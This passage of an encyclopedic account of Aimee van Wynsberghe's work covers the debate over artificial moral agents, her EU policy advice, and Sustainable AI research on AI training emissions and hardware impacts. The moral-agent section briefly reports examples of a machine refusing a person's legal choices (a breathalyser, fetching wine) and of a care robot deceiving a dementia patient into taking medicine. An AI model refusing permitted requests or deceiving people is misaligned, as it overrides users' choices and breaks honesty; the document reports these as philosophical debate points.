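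Alan Winfield, a roboticist who has built simple ethical robots, agreed that explicit moral agents are not inevitable. Fabio Fossa, a philosopher, objected that Corti proves little because it only assists a person. He argued that if a task requires moral judgement when a human does it, automating the whole task means handing over that judgement too. Formosa and Ryan gave the example of a self-driving car that is about to crash and has no time to consult a human.

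These replies do not establish the claim of inevitability, and Fossa admitted that people could forbid such automation, though he doubted that they would. They do establish the narrower point that a company that fully automates driving or an emergency service cannot avoid the moral choices in that work by declining to call its product a moral agent.

#### Preventing harm

The second argument is that robots can hurt people and that moral reasoning would prevent this. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answered that there are already ways of making machines safe. Lawnmowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. They argued that makers should call a robot designed to prevent harm "safe". They thought the word "moral" also misled buyers by suggesting that the machine cared about them, and that sellers could profit from this.

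Fossa replied with the example of a patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating. A robot that kept feeding her without injuring her would be safe but would be doing something wrong. Formosa and Ryan listed three kinds of cases in which safety is not enough: when doing nothing allows harm, when a machine has to choose between the safety of different people, and when safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine.

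The feeding example shows that ethics cannot be reduced to safety, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins had already rejected that reduction. It does not show that the robot needs moral reasoning, since a designer could program it to stop and call a nurse whenever a patient refuses food. Van Wynsberghe had taken that approach with the wee-bot, her imagined urine-collecting robot, which waits for the nurse at each important step. The case for a moral agent is stronger when no human can respond in time, as in a crash, or when no human is available. Poulsen and the machine ethicists Susan and Michael Anderson stressed the second situation because carers are in short supply.

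#### Complexity

Some machine ethicists argued that engineers cannot foresee everything a complex robot will do, so the robot needs moral competence to govern itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins instead proposed limiting where such machines operate. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, but this is harmless because it can only play Go.

Winfield also rejected the argument from complexity, since every robot is somewhat unpredictable in the real world. Formosa and Ryan thought that the AlphaGo solution would not work for cars. Robbins had suggested in 2020 that self-driving cars could have special zones without pedestrians or human drivers, much as a dishwasher encloses the washing-up in a box. Formosa and Ryan replied that people outside the zones would still be exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous, and that cars inside the zones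 could still break down in front of one another. Limiting the setting is a good answer for a machine with a narrow job, but it sacrifices more when the machine would be more useful elsewhere.

#### Public trust

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins considered whom or what the public might be trusting if robots had moral reasoning. People would need to know how an algorithm works to trust it, a code of conduct to trust designers, and standards and certificates to trust the development process. Fairtrade was one of the models for these standards and certificates, as it was for the foundation's quality mark. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also saw an inconsistency in promoting moral agents both because robots are unpredictable and because people would trust them.

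The replies conceded most of this argument. Winfield doubted that moral agents would increase trust and noted that nobody had run field trials to find out. He wanted every care robot to be able to explain in plain language why it had just done something. Erica Neely, a philosopher, pointed out that people trust one another without full transparency or perfect consistency. Formosa and Ryan concluded that trust counts neither for nor against moral agents in general. They gave an example in which moral reasoning might reduce trust by leading a care robot to deceive a patient with dementia into taking medicine.

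#### Preventing immoral use

In reply to the argument that a robot with moral reasoning might refuse to help a burglar, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins said that misuse is often hard to identify and that a robot that refuses orders restricts human freedom. They described a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner by car, but her car's breathalyser will not let the engine start. They also asked whether a robot should bring an elderly person a fourth glass of wine.

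Neely thought that preventing misuse was a bad reason for building moral agents, because people can misuse almost anything. She thought a care robot should probably refuse to fetch the wine, since the patient had agreed to have it look after their health, but a general household robot should fetch it. Formosa and Ryan said that a helper should usually bring the wine out of respect for the person's choice. They argued that the other example supports building moral agents, because an ordinary breathalyser already traps the woman and only a system able to consider her situation could let her go.

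The point about the breathalyser is fair, but people can manipulate a system that makes exceptions. The evidence comes from Winfield, who with a colleague had turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than a line of code. He concluded that such robots are unusually dangerous if hacked.

#### Better moral reasoning than ours

Some machine ethicists expected machines to reason better than people because machines do not get tired, angry or selfish. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that military robots would not rape or pillage. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins objected that calling a machine's judgements better requires a standard of moral truth, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists and how anyone could know it. They added that good judgement may also need emotions. They also shared Vallor's worry that people who left decisions to machines might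 lose their own moral skills, even if the machines did reason better.

Formosa and Ryan argued that comparing human and machine decisions needs no theory of moral truth. In the second before a crash, a human driver acts on instinct, while a computer may have time to take the relevant considerations into account. On almost any view of ethics, this improves the procedure, though it does not guarantee a better choice. They took the loss of moral skills seriously but thought people would keep practising them in relationships and politics and through literature and games. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas held that people agree enough on human rights to use them as a starting point, and the Andersons would allow autonomous machines only in areas where ethicists agree.

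Winfield ran experiments that gave a simple robot an ethical dilemma, and he concluded that expecting robots to resolve dilemmas better than humans was a fallacy.

#### Understanding morality

Machine ethicists also hoped to learn about morality by trying to program it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that people do not reason by applying ethical theories. Emotion, evolution and irrelevant details of the situation influence their judgments, so a program built on a theory would reveal little about human morality.

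This is their weakest objection, because it covers only one of the things researchers might learn. The Andersons said that their software had extracted from experts' judgements a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. Whether or not the principle is important, we learn something from it about what those judgements have in common. Winfield valued his robots as working models of a theory of how minds predict the consequences of actions.

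#### The proposed moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins concluded that machine ethicists had not justified their project and should offer better reasons for it. In the meantime, they called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, but academics would remain free to study them. This narrows the dispute with Poulsen and colleagues, all eight of whom thought research on moral agents was worthwhile. Poulsen and the Andersons wanted to use such agents, but only within limits. Winfield doubted that using them in the real world was wise at all, yet he called the moratorium premature because commercial development had not begun.

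### The dispute in the age of language models

Winfield's objection no longer holds. Companies now sell language models they have trained to weigh values such as honesty, helpfulness and avoiding harm. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models with a written constitution. The 2018 definition covered only robots, but a model that grants some requests and refuses others without human review fits the rest of it reasonably well. Formosa and Ryan had included conversational software and said that a neural network trained on ethical data could count as an explicit moral agent.

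The moratorium therefore failed in practice, and the AlphaGo solution is of little use for a product that attracts people mainly because they can ask it anything. Situations like the wine example have also become common. Developers have to decide how a model should respond when a user wants something legal but unwise, and they cannot foresee each conversation. This strengthens the case for giving such systems some ability to weigh values, but it does not settle whose values they should use or make the weighing easy to inspect.

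Philosophers do not agree either. In 2025 Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, reviewed ten papers published between 2017 and 2024. They found one that openly supported developing moral agents, by Formosa and Ryan, and two that opposed it, including van Wynsberghe and Robbins' paper. They classed the other seven as neutral. A single reviewer chose this small sample by following citations and left out studies of users, so the review describes a discussion among specialists rather than the balance of expert opinion.

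Reiter and colleagues thought that artificial moral agents could bring large benefits if researchers solved the ethical problems first. They partly agreed with van Wynsberghe that such machines are not inevitable, because regulators can still require human oversight. Responsibility was the most discussed subject in the papers they reviewed. One paper reported that when an AI system causes harm that seems intentional, people often blame the system as well as its developers and the company. The foundation had feared something close to this, because blaming a machine may let a company escape some of the blame.

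Formosa and Ryan regarded this as a practical problem. The law can make manufacturers or owners liable for a self-driving car, or make its users pay for insurance, just as it holds people responsible for dogs they do not fully control. Van Wynsberghe could accept such rules because they keep responsibility with people. But under them, building a machine that weighs values need not reduce anyone's responsibility, which would remove one of the main reasons for opposing such machines.

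The remaining disagreement is partly over words. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues from virtue ethics that a machine may behave exactly like a good person and still not be a moral agent, because it cannot act for the right reasons. Fossa had already proposed calling such machines morally sensitive tools. That term fits van Wynsberghe's view of responsibility better than "moral agent" does, and it allows for the behaviour that machine ethicists want.

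### Advice to European institutions

Van Wynsberghe also took her view of responsibility into European policy, serving on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI from 2018 to 2020. The group's 2019 ethics guidelines set seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, accountability, and social and environmental well-being. She and two other members of the group, Catelijne Muller and Virginia Dignum, founded ALLAI, which promotes responsible AI.

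In 2020 she wrote a study for the European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence: from ethics to policy*. She described the introduction of AI as an experiment on society, so it should meet ethical conditions, as other experiments on people do. Her proposals included certificates for data quality, an ethical assessment before an organisation puts a system into use, and a published report on how the organisation responded to that assessment. The quality mark had been voluntary for companies, but here she asked lawmakers to consider making scrutiny compulsory.

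## Sustainable AI and the institutions at Bonn

In her study for the European Parliament, van Wynsberghe had asked for safeguards for people. A week after she started at Bonn in February 2021, the journal *AI and Ethics* accepted her short opinion paper, in which she also asked for safeguards for the planet. As far as she knew, it was the first academic article to try to define Sustainable AI.

In *Sustainable AI*, van Wynsberghe (2021) described sustainable AI as both a field of research and a movement to change the whole life of AI products, from the first idea to regulation, "towards greater ecological integrity and social justice". She divided it into two branches. AI for sustainability means using AI to pursue environmental or social goals, such as bringing clean energy to more people. The sustainability of AI concerns the harm AI itself causes, such as the emissions from training a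 model.

Well-known organisations such as AI4Good already supported the first branch. She called the second "underdeveloped, under-researched and under-funded". She could find only a few studies that had measured emissions, and AI ethicists had mostly been writing about bias, privacy and unexplainable decisions, though she did not count papers or grants to prove her claim. She argued for correcting the imbalance because a system that helps the climate also uses energy, and nobody can tell whether it helps on balance without knowing how much.

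### The five-cars estimate

Her most striking evidence was an estimate by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, that training a single language model could emit as much carbon dioxide as five cars over their lifetimes. They ran several language models for up to a day each, recorded the power draw, and multiplied it by the developers' reported training times. They then added 58 percent for cooling and other overheads and converted the total to carbon dioxide using the average emissions of US electricity.

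Their highest result, 626,155 pounds or 284 tonnes, was for a neural architecture search, in which software tries out many designs to find a better one. Training one large Transformer, the kind of model the search was meant to improve, came to 192 pounds. In her introduction, van Wynsberghe attributed the 284 tonnes to training a single model, and she mentioned the search only later.

The estimate for the search was also wrong. Two months after her paper, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) gave the true figure as 3.2 tonnes, about 6 percent of one car's lifetime emissions. Google had an interest in a low number, but the figure came from its own measurements. Google had run the search on a small substitute task, whereas Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size training. Their energy estimate was 18.7 times too high for an average organisation, and their emissions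 estimate was 88 times too high for Google's efficient data centres.

The figure kept spreading after the correction. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) trace its fame to a tweet by one of the 2019 paper's authors, which MIT Technology Review and Forbes picked up. Strubell co-wrote this later study too. In April 2025 the team checked 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use, and nine still repeated the comparison with cars.

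Five cars, however, is now far too low a figure for large models. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, or about 200 cars. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of openly released models, estimates it at between 4,240 and 18,870 tonnes.

Even these figures usually leave out most of the work. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the whole development of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The final training runs produced only 647 of the 4,251 tonnes. Experiments and failed runs produced 2,757, and generating artificial training data and manufacturing the hardware produced the rest.

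| Workload | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One large Transformer | 0.09 | Strubell and colleagues |
| Architecture search, first estimate | 284 | Strubell and colleagues |
| The same search, corrected | 3.2 | *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* |
| GPT-3, training | 552 | *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* |
| Olmo 3, final runs | 647 | Morrison and colleagues |
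| Olmo 3, whole development | 4,251 | Morrison and colleagues |
| Llama 3 family, training | 11,390 | Meta, cited by Luccioni and colleagues |

*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) supported its forecast with a 65-fold cut in emissions within two years from better models, chips and data centres. *How Green Can AI Be?* (2024) found instead that developers had used efficiency gains to train bigger models, and that cleaner electricity seemed insufficient to curb the growth. The Olmo total fits the second paper's findings, since it was about eight times what Morrison and colleagues had reported for an earlier series of models.

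### A search that saved energy

With its emissions estimate corrected, the search is a useful test of van Wynsberghe's two branches because researchers have measured both the emissions it produced and those it saved. It found a design, the Evolved Transformer, that reached the same accuracy in translation with 25 percent less energy. Google then used the design for a chatbot called Meena and saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about 15 times what the search had produced. Whatever Google's motives, the search appears to have clearly reduced emissions overall.

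But training Meena still emitted 96 tonnes. The search reduced emissions only if Google would have trained the chatbot anyway with the older design. If more efficient training encouraged the company to train it, the search added to emissions. The distinction is useful because it leads evaluators to look for both figures, but it does not show what would have happened otherwise.

### Should carbon decide which uses to permit?

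Van Wynsberghe responded to the early figures by proposing that public and private institutions create a "proportionality framework" to judge whether a task justifies the emissions from training or adapting a model for it. Companies would have to use software such as Carbontracker, which predicts the emissions of a training run and lets the user stop the run if they are too high. She thought that adapting a language model to recruit staff, or to predict which employees might quit, would fail this test because such uses were too "menial" and too ethically doubtful to justify the environmental harm.

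The principle is reasonable, since emissions harm people who gain nothing from the system, and societies can choose not to use AI for everything. But the recruitment example has little to do with carbon. The main objection to such software is that it may treat applicants unfairly, which switching to solar power would not change.

The emissions are also smaller than she supposed. She concluded from Strubell and colleagues' work that tuning a model emits more than training it. They had estimated that fitting a model to a new dataset takes 24 training runs, but developers now usually start from a finished model. By Morrison and colleagues' figures, the final runs that turned the larger Olmo base model into one that follows instructions emitted 1.9 tonnes, compared with 503 tonnes for the base model. Failed attempts could multiply the 1.9 tonnes tenfold or more. Even then, a regulator who banned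 hiring software for emitting a few dozen tonnes would have to ban many other things by the same standard.

It is also unclear which task the 503 tonnes should be attributed to, because developers train a base model once for uses they cannot list in advance. A fixed limit on each run would not account for later savings, and a strict one could have prevented the search that reduced emissions from training Meena. Proportionality is more useful for single decisions that lead to thousands of tonnes of emissions, such as whether to train a new base model or build a data centre.

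### From single systems to infrastructure

Van Wynsberghe's later work moved towards these larger decisions. In *Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, Robbins and van Wynsberghe (2022) argued that AI, besides improving existing infrastructure such as transport and energy, is becoming infrastructure itself, on which other services will depend. Infrastructure is hard to abandon, so societies may discover that it is unsustainable only once they can no longer do without it. In an interview with AlgorithmWatch, *Stuck in an Unsustainable Infrastructure* (2022), van Wynsberghe said that only regulation could hold large technology companies accountable for the hidden costs.

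The risk of lock-in is greater when the public cannot see those environmental effects, and disclosure has worsened since she wrote. Luccioni and colleagues found that direct reporting peaked in 2022, when developers published energy or emissions data for 10 percent of notable models. In May 2025, 84 percent of language-model use on OpenRouter, a popular platform, was of models whose developers had released too little information for outsiders to estimate their energy use or emissions.

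In *From an Ethics of Carefulness to an Ethics of Desirability* (2022), Bolte, Vandemeulebroucke and van Wynsberghe questioned whether limiting harm was enough. An ethics of carefulness is about how to build and use a system with less damage, while an ethics of desirability is first about whether people want a future with that system in it. In 2023, van Wynsberghe and Sophia Falk, a colleague at Bonn, proposed a three-tiered model for deciding what deserves to be called AI for sustainability, so that a green purpose alone would not be enough.

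In 2024 she and Larissa Bolte returned to her claim that Sustainable AI begins a "third wave" of AI ethics. In her account, the first wave was about superintelligence and robot uprisings, and the second was about biased and opaque algorithms. They argued that the third wave differs in approach and is more than the second applied to the environment, because its researchers look for ethical problems in the structures around AI as well as in individual systems.

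In wildlife conservation, software that predicts conflicts between people and animals serves an environmental goal and may have a small carbon footprint. An article from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, reports two risks that a carbon calculation would leave out. Such projects may draw money away from smaller studies done with local people. Institutions in rich countries may also train models on data from poorer countries and then use the results to direct how those countries manage their land.

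### Taking apart a graphics processor

*More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025), which van Wynsberghe co-wrote, examined 16 kinds of environmental impact, whereas most earlier studies of AI's footprint had counted only carbon. The team took apart an Nvidia A100, the graphics processor that developers used most for training AI between 2020 and late 2023. They exposed the silicon inside some components with hot sulphuric acid and measured its area. They then ground up every part except the casing, burned off the plastic at 500 °C, dissolved the remains in acid and measured the elements.

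From these measurements and commercial databases, they estimated the impact of making, shipping, running and discarding one card. They divided this by the card's lifetime in hours, assuming three years at full power, and multiplied the result by the hours needed to train a model. They used 1.08 million hours for BLOOM, an open language model trained in France, and 57 million for GPT-4, trained in Iowa. On these assumptions, training GPT-4 used up the full lifetimes of about 2,170 cards.

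To compare different kinds of damage, they expressed each as a number of personal budgets. One budget is an equal share, for one person in one year, of what the planet can bear. The results for GPT-4 included these:

| Impact | Main source | Personal budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Running the cards (96.8%) | 11,522 |
| Use of fossil resources | Running the cards (96.2%) | 3,943 |
| Toxicity linked to cancer | Making the cards (94.5%) | 708 |
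| Use of minerals and metals | Making the cards (71.2%) | 678 |

A study of electricity alone would therefore miss almost all of the cancer-related toxicity. Most of the toxicity from manufacturing comes from the copper in the heatsink, the part that carries heat away from the chip. The people affected probably live near mines and factories, and many will never use the models. The method cannot identify them or distinguish severe harm to one person from slight harm to a million.

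Climate change was GPT-4's largest impact by Falk and colleagues' own measure, about 16 times the cancer-related one, although they warn against "carbon tunnel vision". Their warning applies more where electricity is cleaner. Training BLOOM on mostly nuclear power used 53 climate budgets but nearly 200 budgets for fossil resources, which in this method include uranium. Earlier carbon figures were sound, since the direct measurements barely changed the carbon estimate for a card. The other figures did need this work, as the estimate for minerals and metals rose by about a third.

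The GPT-4 results are rough. The training hours come from unofficial sources, and the study leaves out servers, cooling and buildings. Using another database changed the chip's climate impact by around 50 percent, and shortening a card's life to one year roughly tripled the cancer-related toxicity. The study also covers only training. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies running finished models as a main source of energy use and carbon emissions over their lifetimes, and AI agents add to both by calling a model repeatedly.

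*From FLOPs to Footprints* (2025), a follow-up by Falk, Corrêa, van Wynsberghe and colleagues, found that the A100 contains 32 elements and is about 90 percent heavy metals. It estimated that training GPT-4 took between 1,174 and 8,800 cards, depending on how efficiently the software used them and how long they lasted. Raising that efficiency from 20 to 60 percent would cut the number by 67 percent, and keeping cards for three years instead of one would cut it by about as much. Operators can act on these findings, although working the cards harder may also wear them out sooner. ADEME, the French environment agency, extended the A100 research in *Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

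### Sustaining what, and for whom?

The purpose of Sustainable AI would remain unsettled even with better measurements. In *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, Owe and Baum (2021) objected that work on AI and sustainability leaves unclear what people should sustain and for whom. Van Wynsberghe's paper does list three things to sustain: environmental resources for present and future generations, economic models, and the values fundamental to a given society. The first is clear enough, but the other two are not, because some economies depend on coal and some societies have unjust values.

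In *Artificial Intelligence, Power and Sustainability* (2025), Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe came closer to an answer by asking which AI practices people want to maintain and which they want to repair or change. They accept that some things should not last, but people with opposing interests will sort the practices differently. Owe and Baum also noted that concern for the future can be a reason to study long-term AI. This point counts against van Wynsberghe's earlier dismissal of the first wave's interest in superintelligence as fanciful.

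On the "for whom" half of the objection, *The ethics of sustainable AI* (2023) criticises current approaches as centred on humans and argues that all sentient animals should count. *Ethics for Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) looks for a firmer foundation in care ethics and in Hans Jonas's ethics of responsibility. Van Wynsberghe had built her method for care robots on care ethics, but her version required reciprocity, and people not yet born cannot give anything back. Jonas suits her purpose better because he did not make responsibility depend on getting something in return.

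Other critics worry about how companies and governments will use the term. In *Beware of sustainable AI! Uses and abuses of a worthy goal*, Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel (2023) accepted the distinction between the two branches but thought it needed elaboration. *The Problem of Sustainable AI* goes further and argues that enthusiasm for the idea takes over genuine climate solutions and creates an illusion of progress. This criticism applies more to the first branch than to the second, which exists to expose the harms that such enthusiasm hides. The shared name is still a weakness, since a company can advertise a climate project as sustainable AI without publishing its own emissions.

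### The institute and the lab

The Institute for Science and Ethics, where van Wynsberghe pursues this programme, is much older than her chair. The universities of Bonn and Essen, the Jülich research centre and the German Aerospace Center started it in 1993, and a registered association sponsored it. It became a central research unit of the University of Bonn on 1 January 2010. According to the institute's *About the IWE*, van Wynsberghe overhauled its strategy and organisation and introduced a focus on guidelines for "green, proportionate and sustainable" AI. The institute now works on bioethics, environmental ethics and AI ethics. The goals it set for 2025, such as a stronger research community and more visibility, are too vague to check.

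She founded the Bonn Sustainable AI Lab within the institute and officially launched it on 25 November 2021. The Humboldt Professorship funds it. Its researchers measure the environmental effects of AI, look for ways to reduce them, and study AI in settings such as healthcare, cities and work. The lab also hosts artists. It took an artwork to COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, shortly before the launch, and held a discussion at COP27 a year later.

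In June 2021, before the Bonn Sustainable AI Lab officially opened, the university held what the lab calls the world's first international conference on Sustainable AI, with the aim of creating a research community. The second conference, from 30 May to 1 June 2023, dealt with countries that supply materials for AI or receive its waste but may never benefit from it. The lab prepared for this theme with a workshop in Ghana in 2022, and one of the keynote speakers, Caesar Atuire, came from the University of Ghana. The lab scheduled the third conference, on the future of Sustainable AI, for 16 to 18 September 2025.

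Bonn also shares a 3.8 million euro grant with the University of Cambridge for a project called Desirable Digitalisation. The grant, from the German foundation Stiftung Mercator, is slightly larger in total than van Wynsberghe's Humboldt award. The Institute for Science and Ethics says the project aims to ensure that AI supports core human values, and cites racial bias in healthcare and misinformation as examples of what can go wrong. The project broadened the work at Bonn beyond AI's environmental impact.

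In 2021 van Wynsberghe called on governments to set up task forces to seek expert advice on AI's environmental impact. In 2025 she joined the German environment ministry's expert group on AI and sustainability, which is close to what she had asked for. The lab's finances are less certain, because the normal five-year term of its Humboldt funding ended in January 2026.
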